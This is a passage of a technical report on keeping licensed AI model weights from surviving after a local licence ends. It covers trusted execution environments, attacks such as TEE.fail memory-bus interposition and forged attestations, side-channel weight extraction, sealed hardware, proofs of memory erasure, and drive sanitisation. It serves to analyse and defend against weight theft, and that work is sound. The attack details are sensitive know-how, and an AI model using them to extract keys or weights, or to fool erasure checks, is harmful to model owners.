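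Neither the tests nor the hardware runs show that an environment wipes its key when a lease lapses. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program cannot establish this. The program can mark the key as deleted while its 32 bytes remain in memory until something overwrites them. The decrypted weights must also be cleared, and they are much larger than the key and spread over eight accelerators. Any leftover data is inside the TEE, where the licensee should not be able to read it, and is lost when the power is cut. But the licensee controls the power, and could leave the environment running for months after the lease lapses while it looks for a way into the TEE.

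### The cost in speed

The only performance figures here are NVIDIA's own. The company ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on its HGX B300 hardware with and without protection, using 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. With inputs of 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), the protected system produced 1.0–3.6% less text per second. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, it produced 2.0–7.5% less. NVIDIA summarizes performance as "nearly identical (up to 98%)", which describes only the better results.

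NVIDIA gives two reasons for the slowdown. Encryption adds some overhead to each piece of work sent to an accelerator, which affects small pieces more, and data moves more slowly from the processor to the accelerators.

At the worst figure, a licensee with eight accelerators would lose about 0.6 of one accelerator's output. Most customers could probably accept that loss to get a model they could not otherwise have on their premises. But the figures are for a model that is already running, and they exclude the time needed to load and decrypt it, which could be noticeable after each restart for a 1 TB model.

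### What the licensor gains

If neither the key nor the plaintext weights ever left the TEE during the twelve months, the licensee cannot read its encrypted copies after the last lease runs out, however many it has. The licensor has then revoked access, but can restore it if, for example, a late payment arrives.

If the licensor then destroys its own copies of the key, the licensee's loss of access becomes permanent. This is called cryptographic erasure. The licensor loses nothing, since it still has the original model. But it must have used a separate key for each licensee, because destroying a shared key would also cut off the other customers.

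Encrypted weights with expiring keys establish the fourth of the five claims about a model that is "gone", that the licensee has no usable copy anywhere. This assurance depends on what the hardware and the serving program have prevented since the first day, because a single leak of the key, at any time, unlocks every encrypted copy the licensee has kept.

Attestation cannot confirm that the signing key has stayed in the chip. Help Net Security notes that physical attacks on these chips have been documented, and that a signature made with an extracted key looks the same as one made by the chip.

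### Approved programs that let the weights out

The weights can also leak when the hardware works perfectly. Siddique writes, "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." A measurement identifies a program without showing that the program is safe. If the serving software has a command for saving a fine-tuned model to an ordinary disk, and the licensor approved that software, the broker will release the key to it, and the licensee can save the model and keep the copy. A crash report containing part of the program's memory could also leak the weights by accident.

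The licensor is fairly well placed to prevent this because it normally builds the program itself. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* recommends leaving out unnecessary software and disabling the usual administrator logins. Any emergency access needs separate approval, and temporary readable files must stay inside the protected environment, which cleans them up at shutdown. These rules remove the obvious ways to extract the weights, but bugs can create others. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities first among the threats its design does not protect against, and a modern serving program is large enough to have some. If a bug lets a specially written request read the program's memory, the licensor can patch it and withdraw the old version within a day, but it cannot recall weights already taken.

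Outside review of the serving software would help. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish the full serving software for one of its products so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. The product protects customers' data from Cohere, whereas a licensor needs to protect its weights from the licensee, but auditors would read the same code to look for leaks of prompts or weights. A licensee also has reason to want such a review before it lets a sealed program process its confidential records.

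Auditors can do much less about the layer underneath. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's protection for accelerators, describes a proprietary and highly complex system that is hard for outsiders to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could test whether data stays protected on the routes between the processor and the accelerator. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

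## Attacks by a licensee who owns the hardware, and sealed devices

Chip makers built server TEEs mainly for cloud computing, where a customer's secrets sit on a machine that another company runs and guards. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for proving which data centre a protected program runs in, assumes the data centre is a disinterested third party because tampering with its own servers would ruin its reputation. A licence to run weights locally removes that third party, since the licensee owns the server, controls the room it is in, and employs the people who would notice someone opening the case.

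The licensee also has the server for twelve months and can practise on identical machines. It needs to succeed only once, because withholding a key has no effect on weights it has already decrypted and saved. The risk grows with the number of customers. If each of 100 licensees has an independent 1% chance of extracting the same model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Giving each licensee a separate key doesn't reduce this risk, since all the keys unlock the same weights.

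The licensor's one advantage is that the attack has to succeed while the environment holds the model's key or the broker will still release it. After that, breaking into the chip yields only an encrypted file.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack that a determined licensee could plausibly carry out. Intel and AMD acknowledged it in October 2025. The attack records the traffic between a server's processor and its main memory, using a device inserted at a memory slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the equipment in *TEE.fail* used secondhand parts and cost under $1,000. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which the licensee's administrator already has.

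The processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory, so the recording contains only encrypted data, but that data can still reveal information. Current server processors use deterministic memory encryption, so the same data at the same address, under the same key, always gives the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can therefore see when a value repeats without decrypting anything. If the value has only a few possibilities, the eavesdropper can eventually work out which ciphertext stands for which value. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes this as building a dictionary.

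Such a dictionary would be nearly useless against the weights themselves, because the encryption works on 16-byte blocks. Each block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations of values to list. The researchers instead targeted something much smaller, the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations. They extracted it from a machine with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. With that key they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, even one without a TEE.

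A broker would accept such an attestation as proof of a protected environment and send the model's key to an ordinary program that the licensee could read. The licensee could then decrypt the whole model.

The broker in the running example would also want evidence from the eight accelerators. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's checks without breaking its signing keys, by presenting a genuine accelerator attestation from a different computer as their own. Meanwhile, they ran a language model's user interface outside any protection. The accelerator's signature shows only that a genuine accelerator exists somewhere. The broker has to rely on the processor's attestation to know that both are in the same machine, and the researchers could forge that attestation.

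Better protection for Intel's attestation key would not be enough, because keys can also be taken directly from protected memory, where a licensor's serving program keeps the model's key. In another test, the researchers took a key from a protected program belonging to Secret, a blockchain network, which gave them the master key that all the network's validating machines shared. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a feature AMD had added to hide ciphertext from other software.

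### What the chip makers cover

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel also left its position unchanged in its notice. It explains elsewhere that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and cannot stop that person from altering or replaying data, a limit it says it published in 2021. Both companies had already taken the same view of Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven says uses a module costing less than 50 euros.

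The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to this in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly what these systems are supposed to withstand. Even if he is right, a licensor can't rely on them to stop physical attacks when their makers disclaim that protection.

NVIDIA's documents are easier to misread. The company's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks and lists preventing data leaks through devices inserted on the memory bus as a goal. But it leaves the encryption of the server's main memory to the processor makers, who exclude that same attack. A licensor who read only NVIDIA's paper could easily believe that someone had dealt with attacks on the memory bus.

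A software update cannot fix it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors in this way. An earlier Intel design for PCs encrypted the same data differently each time, but it covered no more than 512 MB, while the server design had to cover up to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

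Recent Intel processors have an optional integrity mode, which stores a short check value with each small piece of memory and verifies it when that memory is read (Intel, 2026). This helps against Battering RAM, which interferes with memory addresses. But it can't detect the TEE.fail device, which only observes memory traffic and changes nothing.

New chips could avoid the weakness. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a design for small devices whose processor and accelerator share one memory. The weights stay encrypted in that memory, and their key goes straight from a protected part of the chip to the decryption circuit. Someone who tapped the memory would get the encrypted weights but not the key. The server in the running example doesn't use this design.

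### Checking which processor it is, and where

Chuang and colleagues recommend two precautions for existing chips. A service can check that a machine is in a secure data centre. More strictly, it can release secrets only to individual processors on an approved list.

Sakurai's system does this with certificates. The organisation that guards a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the broker compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. The comparison adds about five milliseconds. An attacker can't pass this check with a key stolen from another processor, because the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to its processor.

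Intel is developing something similar. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement of who owns a particular machine. Intel's tool makes the statement valid for five years by default, so a licensor would want to set a shorter period for a 12-month licence.

In the running example, however, the statement would correctly name the licensee as the owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) also notes that users must trust the place where the machine is. A location check could prove that the server is in the licensee's building, but the licensor already knows this and is concerned because of it.

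An approved list is still worth having. It prevents the licensee from breaking some other processor of an accepted type, perhaps a secondhand one, and using its key to request the weights. The licensee has to attack the licensed server itself, and risks damaging a machine it needs. The location check also becomes useful if the licensee agrees to keep the server in a data centre that both sides trust. A company that mainly wants its own hardware might accept this, but a laboratory with an isolated network probably couldn't.

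### The accelerators' own memory

While the model runs, each accelerator holds about 125 GB of weights in its own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that this memory is unencrypted even when NVIDIA's protection is switched on. The accelerator controls which programs can read the memory, but anyone who managed to probe the memory chips could read the weights. Probing the chips would be much harder than TEE.fail, because an H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, with no slot for inserting a device. On the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is external to the processor, NVIDIA does encrypt the traffic between the two.

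Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights in memory so that a raw capture is difficult to reassemble. They present this as a way to make attacks harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The method requires a trustworthy operating system, so a licensor could use it only inside a TEE.

Data could also leak through the connections between accelerators. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for servers with eight Hopper-generation accelerators such as the H200s in the running example, leaves these connections unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could intercept the data but adds that equipment for decoding NVIDIA's proprietary signals may be hard to find. Once the model is loaded, the connections carry mainly intermediate results, so an eavesdropper would probably learn more about the licensee's data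 than about the weights. The newer B200 and B300 systems encrypt this traffic.

An attacker may be able to read the weights with software alone. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. An ordinary program flipped bits that gave it access to all the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and then read a language model's weights. The card had error correction switched off, and the researchers know of no such attack on the type of memory in server accelerators. The licensee's program would also have to share an accelerator with the licensor's, which the licensor could forbid.

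Other recent attacks have targeted AMD's processors. Fabricked, reported by Tom's Hardware, lets a server's operator read a protected virtual machine and forge its attestations without touching the hardware. The researchers reported a 100% success rate. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed an attack that requires physical access and could run the attacker's code on the security processor behind AMD's TEE. AMD fixed it even though it was out of scope, releasing the updates between November 2025 and April 2026. The broker can refuse machines that lack such updates, but no update can fix deterministic memory encryption.

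### Reading weights from power and radio signals

A chip's power draw and faint radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. Correlation power analysis uses these variations to recover secrets. The attacker supplies known inputs, guesses a weight's value, and predicts how the signal should vary across inputs if the guess is right. After many measurements, the guess whose predictions fit best is probably correct. A licensee is well placed to try this because it chooses the model's inputs.

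In *Kraken* (March 2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues were the first to extract weights from Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic for large models on NVIDIA's chips. They held a probe close to the exposed silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Their target was a two-layer image network with 32 small filters in each layer. Such a network would normally have about 10,000 weights, while the licensed model has 500 billion, fifty million times as many.

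The researchers also detected signals from a language model running on an RTX 4090 graphics card 100 cm away, through glass. Detecting a signal that depends on the weights falls far short of copying the model. The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory.

They note that size matters less when someone has fine-tuned a public model by changing a small subset of its weights, because an attacker then needs only the changes. This is a serious concern for a company that licenses a lightly modified open model, but less of one for a licensor that has never released any of its weights.

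In November 2026, three of the same researchers contributed to a much more pessimistic paper about such attacks, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). The team simulated an attacker who could measure the signal without noise, which is far better than any real instrument can do. They counted the measurements needed to build a copy about as accurate as the original, and included AES, a standard encryption method, for comparison.

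| Target | Measurements needed without noise |
|---|---|
| AES key | fewer than 10 |
| Simple network, 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, 21 layers | more than 200,000 |

The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers but seemed to depend little on the number of weights. One reason is that a network discards information from layer to layer, so values in later layers vary less between inputs and give the attacker less information. Rounding is another problem, because adding a small number to a large one may not change the stored result, and several guesses then predict the same signal.

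Even a small amount of noise could multiply the number of measurements needed by a hundred. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements. Qaiss and colleagues note that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, mostly from shallow layers of small models, or assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding weights.

By a rough extrapolation, this is still far from the licensed model. The requirement rose fourfold between 8 and 11 layers. If it kept rising at that rate, a 100-layer network would need about 10²² noise-free measurements, while a licensee taking a million every second for a year would collect about 3 × 10¹³. The extrapolation rests on two image networks of different designs, so the exact figure is unreliable, and a better method could lower it. The two papers are compatible, because *Kraken* makes each measurement more informative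 and the later work shows that a deep network needs far more measurements than anyone has yet taken.

A licensor should worry most about the first row of the table. The weights arrive encrypted, and some circuit has to use the key to decrypt them. An attacker who could measure that circuit might need very little data to recover the key, and would then have no reason to attack the 500 billion weights directly. Chip designers have worked for decades on hiding keys from this kind of measurement, so a licensor should ask whether the decryption circuit has such protection.

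### A sealed device that the licensor owns

TEE.fail requires access to a memory slot, so the licensor could put the slots out of reach by supplying its own server in a sealed case and taking it back when the licence ended. Banks already keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in small sealed computers called hardware security modules.

A tamper-evident case shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responding case uses sensors to detect the intrusion and erases the keys inside before the intruder can reach them. Its sensors need a battery, because otherwise the licensee could switch off the power, open the case, add a listening device and close it again.

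The US government standard FIPS 140-3 sets four levels of physical security for devices that handle keys:

- Level 1 requires ordinary production-quality components.
- Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals that break when someone opens the device.
- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires the device to detect and respond to penetration from any direction, including drilling. It must also protect its keys if someone pushes the temperature or voltage outside the normal range.

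Accredited laboratories test a design against these requirements. A certificate does not show that the device would resist a well-funded attacker who had it for a year. It also covers only the parts inside a stated boundary, typically a plug-in card or a small box. A licensor could install a Level 4 module in the server to guard the model's key, but if the module released the key to an ordinary processor outside its boundary, TEE.fail would still work. The seal has to enclose everything that handles the key or the plaintext weights, including all eight accelerators.

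A sealed server is difficult to build. Eight H200s can draw up to 700 watts each, or 5.6 kilowatts together, and every air vent or coolant pipe that removes the heat is a possible way in. The licensee also couldn't replace a failed fan or memory module without triggering the sensors, so it would have to wait for the licensor's engineer. False alarms are less of a problem. If a knock to the case erases the key, the service stops, but the licensor still has the model and can supply a new key after inspecting the server.

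The licensor also needs to know that it got the same device back. A licensee might damage the case while breaking in and return the parts in a replica case. A serial number is easy to copy, so the licensor needs a feature that is random and hard to reproduce. A simple option is to cover the screws with glitter varnish and photograph the pattern before delivery. Another is a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny accidental manufacturing differences. The licensor records some responses before delivery and checks them on return.

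Such a feature identifies only the part it belongs to. Varnish on a lid identifies only the lid, and a circuit identifies only its chip, which the licensee could move into a new case. Some research designs avoid this by wrapping the electronics in a fine conductive mesh and deriving the key from the mesh's electrical properties. A hole in the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer reproduce its key.

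### What an intact return proves

The model runs inside the sealed server, so the licensee can use it without ever having a key to the device. If the server comes back with identifiers that match the licensor's records, and an inspection of the seals, the mesh and the wiring finds no sign of entry, the licensor has good evidence that this is the device it sent and that nobody opened it. This is much better evidence than a returned file could provide.

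Finding no marks on the case doesn't prove that the weights stayed inside. The server needs a network connection to answer requests, and a bug in the serving program could have let the weights out through that connection without marking the case. Measuring power or radio signals from outside leaves no mark either. The inspector may also fail to recognise a careful repair.

A tamper-evident case reveals an intrusion only when someone inspects it. A broken seal that the licensor finds in month twelve may date from month two. The seal is useful evidence for a lawsuit, but the licensee may have been running its own copy for ten months. Inspections during the year would shorten that delay. A tamper-responding case reacts during the intrusion, provided its sensors detect it. If the licensee reports the server stolen, the licensor has nothing to inspect and can only stop renewing the lease and hope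 that the case holds.

The licensee may have its own objections to returning the server. After a year, the server may contain confidential records, and a laboratory like Los Alamos would be very unlikely to let a machine that had processed classified data leave the site. The two sides could instead inspect the server together on site, check its parts against the delivery list, and shred them there. This would protect the licensee's data and destroy any remaining weights, but the server probably cost several hundred thousand dollars. Erasing its memory would be far cheaper, but the licensee would have to prove that the erasure had worked.

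## Proofs that a device's memory has been overwritten

A proof of erasure works by filling the device's memory so that there is no room for anything else. The licensor sends the device as much fresh random data as its memory can hold, then asks for an answer that the device can give only if it has kept all of that data. A correct answer means the old contents are gone. The method needs no secret stored in a chip. It works even if the licensee's administrator has rewritten all the software on the machine, because no program can fit 34 TB of incompressible data into 33 TB of memory.

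### The basic protocol

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the method for cheap wireless sensors. Perito and Tsudik wanted to install new software on a sensor that might be infected, without first finding the infection. In the simplest version, the verifier (here the licensor) sends as many random bits as the sensor can store, and the sensor sends them all back. The sensor must not reply until it has received the last bit, because otherwise it could echo each bit as it arrived and store nothing.

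Suppose a device can hold n bits and secretly keeps y bits of old data. Only n − y bits are left for the random string, so when the device starts to reply, that part of its memory can be in at most 2ⁿ⁻ʸ different states. Each state leads to one reply. The verifier picked one of 2ⁿ possible strings, so

Pr[correct reply] ≤ 2ⁿ⁻ʸ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ʸ

A device that kept just 16 bytes (128 bits) of old data would pass with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ at most, however fast its processor.

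Having the device send all the data back doubles the traffic. A hash of the data would be much shorter, but a device can calculate a hash piece by piece as the data arrives and throw each piece away. Perito and Tsudik instead use a message authentication code (MAC), which is like a hash but also depends on a key. The verifier sends the key last, as the final 128 bits or so. The device cannot start the calculation until it has the key, and by then it must have stored everything else. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, the transfer took 59 seconds and calculating the fastest of three MACs took another 28.

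Spot checks need less calculation. Perito and Tsudik consider a sensor with 5,120 blocks of memory, of which 1% still hold old data. If the verifier checks 512 blocks at random, it misses all the bad ones with probability 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%. (The paper prints 0.06%, but its own formula gives ten times as much.)

Instead of random data, the verifier can fill the device with an encrypted version of the new software, which looks random to anyone without the key. The verifier then releases the key once the device has passed the check. A licensor replacing one version of a model with the next could do the same.

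### Proof of space and attestation

A proof of space shows only that someone has set aside a certain amount of storage, whereas a proof of erasure has to account for the whole memory of one device. *Proofs of Space*, by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, gives the example of an email provider that deters spammers by requiring 100 GB of disk space for every address. The requirement doesn't cover any other disks the user owns, so a licensee could pass such a test by buying a new drive and leaving the old one untouched.

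Using memory does not always erase it. *Proofs of Space* cites a result showing that a program can sometimes do useful work in memory already full of other data and restore that data at the end. A proof of space is more demanding than a proof of erasure in one way, because it has to show that the space is still in use at each later check, not just that the memory was once full of new data.

Attestation of memory contents shows which software a device is running. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) does this for NVIDIA's A100 accelerator without relying on any secret inside it. A program on the accelerator calculates a checksum of its own code, starting from a fresh random challenge, while a verifier on the same machine times it. If someone has altered the program, the checksum is wrong or arrives late. The verifier has to know the accelerator's exact model, number of cores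 and clock speed. The program also has to be as fast as possible, or a cheater could run a quicker version and use the time saved to forge the result.

The checksum covers the program's code, not the gigabytes of other data the accelerator may hold. When a licence ends, overwriting all of the device's memory is a simpler goal for the licensor than establishing what the memory contains.

### Filling the server

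Suppose the server in the running example has 30 TB of flash storage, about a third of what Google's configuration provides for the model's virtual machines. Its eight accelerators have 141 GB of memory each, and it has 2 TB of main memory:

8 × 0.141 TB + 2 TB + 30 TB ≈ 33 TB

A 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 GB per second, so filling the server takes about 44 minutes if the drives can write that fast. The licensor can generate the 33 TB of random data from a secret key during the transfer and generate it again to check the answers, so it does not have to bring the data with it. The guarantee then depends on the strength of the encryption, which a licensor relies on anyway.

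Spot checks work well at this scale. If the licensee kept the whole 1 TB model, about 3% of the random data would be missing, and the licensor could detect this with 99.9% probability using about 230 random questions. If the licensee kept only the 250 GB compressed version, the licensor would need about 910 questions for the same probability, which the server can answer in a few seconds.

These figures depend on the following conditions:

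1. The licensor knows how much writable memory the device has. Perito and Tsudik rule out any change to the hardware, and remark that software checks cannot in general cope with one.
2. The licensee cannot predict or compress the random data.
3. No other machine helps the device between the start of the transfer and the last answer.
4. The program that receives the data and answers the questions needs almost no writable memory, since the verifier cannot fill the space it uses. In its simplest form, Perito and Tsudik's program took about 11 KB, which they assume is in read-only memory, and 200 bytes of working memory. An ordinary server operating system uses gigabytes, so the licensor would have to start the server with a much smaller one.

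A further condition, a time limit, applies when the device generates the data itself.

### Generating the data from a short seed

Sending enough data to fill a sensor's whole memory is slow over its radio. In *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010) reduced the traffic by using functions that have a short description but need a lot of memory to calculate. Each function needs a certain amount of storage, and a device with even slightly less cannot calculate it at all. If the verifier picks a function that only just fits in the device's memory, the device has to overwrite nearly everything stored there to get the answer.

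The drawback is that the work grows with the square of the memory. The server's 33 TB is about a trillion 32-byte blocks, so the work is about 10²⁴ steps, which would take over three million years at ten billion steps a second. In *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Karvelas and Kiayias (2014) reduced the work so that it grows only slightly faster than the memory, but with a weaker guarantee. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) report in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that that method's security proof covers the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On this server that is about 1 TB, so the other 32 TB could still hold 32 copies of the model.

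In Bursuc and colleagues' own version, the verifier sends the device a short seed that determines a hash function. The device uses this function to calculate a long list of values called labels, each a hash of several earlier ones, and fills its memory with them. The verifier then asks for labels at random. A cheating device can delete some labels to make room for old data and recalculate them when asked, but because of how the labels depend on one another, this takes a long chain of hashes. Each hash in the chain requires the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed it up. The verifier sets a time limit too short for the device to complete the chain.

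If the cheater can use only M of the device's n bits to store the labels, it passes r rounds of questions with probability at most about (M/n)ʳ. For a device with 100 KB of memory and 6 KB of hidden data, 112 rounds reduce this bound to 0.94¹¹², or about one in a thousand.

Many proofs of this kind assume that a cheater either stores each label whole or discards it, a simplification known as the pebbling model. In *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model*, de Rezende, Engström and Reyzin (2026) constructed proofs of space in which a cheater does significantly better by storing combinations of labels. Bursuc and colleagues' bound does not depend on the pebbling model, because they let the cheater process the labels in any way before storing them.

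If the licensor can plug a fast cable into the server, sending all 33 TB would probably take less time than using a short seed. Bursuc and colleagues' method, which uses a short seed, calculates many more labels than it keeps. Ignoring constant factors, it takes roughly 1,600 hashes for each of the server's trillion blocks, or about two days at ten billion hashes a second.

### Help from outside the device

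If a helper machine stores part of the random data, the device can keep some of its old contents and fetch the missing data when the verifier asks for it. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio so that it can communicate only with the verifier. Trujillo-Rasua proved in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) that no protocol works if the helper can be arbitrarily close to the verifier, but that for any minimum distance above zero, some protocol does.

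In 2024, Bursuc and colleagues proved bounds on cheating when the verifier asks one short question at a time and measures how long each reply takes. The bounds hold even if a distant helper has unlimited memory and computing power and can send the device anything it likes between questions, because the helper's reply to the question itself would arrive too late. Earlier software methods had no such proof unless the device was cut off completely. The 2024 work also found that a device can attack Trujillo-Rasua's protocol by discarding data that earlier questions have made irrelevant.

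Timing is much less useful for a server with flash drives. A flash drive typically takes about 0.1 milliseconds to find a block, and in that time a signal travels about 20 km through optical fibre. A helper with the missing data in main memory could therefore be several kilometres away and still answer as fast as the server's own drive would. The licensor's engineer would do better to unplug every cable except the one to the verifier and check for wireless adapters. Even then, the proof would cover only this server, because a licensee with a helper that large could keep the model on the helper.

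### Memory that the random data misses

If 1% of the server's storage is undeclared, the licensee has about 330 GB in which to hide something. That space could hold only a third of the original 1 TB file, too little to run by itself, but it could hold all of the 250 GB compressed version. To rule out that version, the licensor has to account for more than 99.2% of the storage.

Flash drives make this difficult even when nobody is cheating. Flash cells wear out, so a drive has spare blocks and moves data around to spread the wear. *ERASER*, a paper on deleting individual files, points out that these moves replicate data, which works against secure deletion. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive often writes the new data to a different block and leaves the old block unchanged for a while. The computer cannot address the spare blocks directly. If they amount to 7% of the advertised capacity,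 a common figure, 30 TB of flash storage has another 2.1 TB that the random data may not reach, enough for two full copies of the model.

An administrator cannot normally read those blocks, but a licensee with physical control of the drive could remove its memory chips and read them directly, or alter its firmware (the drive's built-in software).

| Memory in the server | Amount | Does the random data reach it? | Does it keep data without power? |
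|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.1 TB | Yes, except working space | No |
| Main memory | 2 TB | Yes, except working space | No |
| Flash storage, declared | 30 TB | Yes | Yes |
| Flash storage, spare blocks | about 2 TB | Not reliably | Yes |
| Firmware chips | megabytes | Usually not | Yes |
| Undeclared drives | unknown | No | Yes |

Firmware chips are too small to hold a model, but one megabyte can hold over 30,000 keys of 32 bytes. A key hidden there would be useful if the licensee also had an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere. To find undeclared drives, the engineer has to open the case and compare every part with the delivery list.

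The licensor can reach the accelerators' memory only through the rest of the server, so a dishonest administrator could leave the weights on an accelerator and put that accelerator's share of the random data in undeclared main memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to detect this. The researchers put a 60 GB block of random data on an NVIDIA H100 and had it run calculations that read the block in an unpredictable order. When the block was in main memory instead, the answers took over 350 milliseconds longer. The test also detected a 72-billion-weight model running on the accelerator, because the model pushed part of the block into main memory.

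That gap is large because it comes from moving the entire block. In the researchers' model, the delay is proportional to the amount of data moved, so moving 1% of the block would add only about 3.5 milliseconds. They call the results statistical indicators rather than cryptographic proof, and they have not measured error rates. The block also leaves about 20 GB of an H100's typical 80 GB of memory unaccounted for. At the end of a licence, the engineer can more simply switch the server off and wait for the accelerators and main memory to lose their contents. The main remaining concern is then the flash storage.

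### Clear, purge and destroy

Companies that retire storage devices usually follow a sanitisation standard instead of running a cryptographic protocol. Chandramouli and Hibbard's guidelines for NIST, which in September 2025 replaced the 2014 edition, are the current version of the best-known one, SP 800-88. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the three levels:

- Clear overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which protects against casual attempts to recover data.
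- Purge uses stronger methods, such as erasing every block or destroying an encryption key, to resist attacks in a laboratory.
- Destroy makes the medium itself unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

On the example server, clearing would overwrite the 30 TB of declared flash storage but could leave the model in the spare blocks. Many drives have a purge command meant to erase the spare blocks too, but the licensor has to trust the drive's report that the command worked. Hao and colleagues criticise the same one-bit return in deletion software. A licensee who had replaced the drive's firmware could make it report success without erasing anything. The new NIST guidelines address how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation of clearing and purging, but a licensor also has to worry about changes the licensee may have made to the drive since it left the factory.

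A sensible procedure would be to purge the drives and then run the proof of erasure. If the firmware is genuine, the purge erases the spare blocks. If it is not, the proof still limits any data the licensee kept to the memory that the random data did not overwrite.

A licence should also specify the method the licensee must use. The new edition of SP 800-88 no longer gives detailed techniques, except for cryptographic erasure (NIST, 2025). It refers users to the IEEE 2883 standard, specifications from the US National Security Agency, or any standard their own organisation approves. A clause that requires only "sanitisation under SP 800-88" would therefore leave the licensee a lot of choice.

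Better hardware could make the drive's report more reliable. CPS-VO, an online research archive, lists a design that lets very small processors prove to an outsider that they have erased their memory, been reset and received new software. The design needs 0.4% more hardware. A similar circuit in a flash drive might extend the proof of erasure to the spare blocks, though the licensor would then depend on that circuit as it depends on a TEE.

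Destroying the drives avoids the need to trust their firmware. The licensor's engineer checks each drive's serial number and tamper marks against the delivery list, removes the drive and keeps it in sight until it goes into the shredder. The shredder has to break the memory chips themselves, since someone could still read a chip that came out whole.

This is much cheaper than shredding the whole server because the licensee has to replace only the drives. It also suits a laboratory that will not let used drives leave the building. It leaves the firmware chips intact, so a cautious licensor could ask the licensee to replace those too.

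### Checking that a security chip deleted a key

If the drives only ever held the weights in encrypted form, the licensor needs to erase a 32-byte key rather than 33 TB of memory. But the key may be inside a security chip whose memory an outsider cannot fill or even measure, which makes a proof of erasure impractical. An alternative for such chips is the Secure Storage and Erasure (SSE) protocol, which Hao and colleagues first published in 2014. They call their approach "trust-but-verify" because the user relies on the chip but can check two of its operations without seeing its code.

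A faulty or dishonest chip might encrypt the data with a predictable key, or with one that its maker also knows. Someone could then still decrypt the data after the chip deleted its copy of the key. SSE lets the user verify that the chip encrypted the data correctly.

For deletion, the user has only the chip's signed statement that it deleted the key. If the key ever turns up, the user can use that statement to prove that the deletion failed. Hao and colleagues ran the protocol on a Java card, a smart card with a very limited processor, so a server's security chip should be able to run it too.

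SSE helps a licensor less than this might suggest, because a licensee who had extracted the key would have good reason to use it secretly, and the licensor would then never see the evidence. If the key did become public, the signed statement would implicate the chip's maker, who may have built the chip properly and had no part in the attack.

Even a perfect result from any of these methods applies only to the device or key that the licensor checked. A 100 Gbit/s link that takes 44 minutes to fill the server with random data could have copied the 1 TB model to another machine in 80 seconds at any time during the licence.

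## Limiting and checking where copies could have gone

A licensor who wants to account for all copies must also know what left the server during the licence. The two sides could put the server in a closed room before the weights arrive, and the licensor could limit and record everything that leaves the room for the next twelve months. If the total data that leaves is smaller than the smallest usable version of the model, there is no usable copy outside. The licensor then only has to overwrite or shred the devices inside. These steps are evidence about all copies because the licensee never had the place to hide a copy that the impossibility argument assumes.

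The record has to begin on the first day and have no gaps. A 1 TB file can leave over a 10 Gbit/s connection in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, so a single unrecorded hour would make the rest of the year's records nearly useless.

### A daily limit on outgoing data

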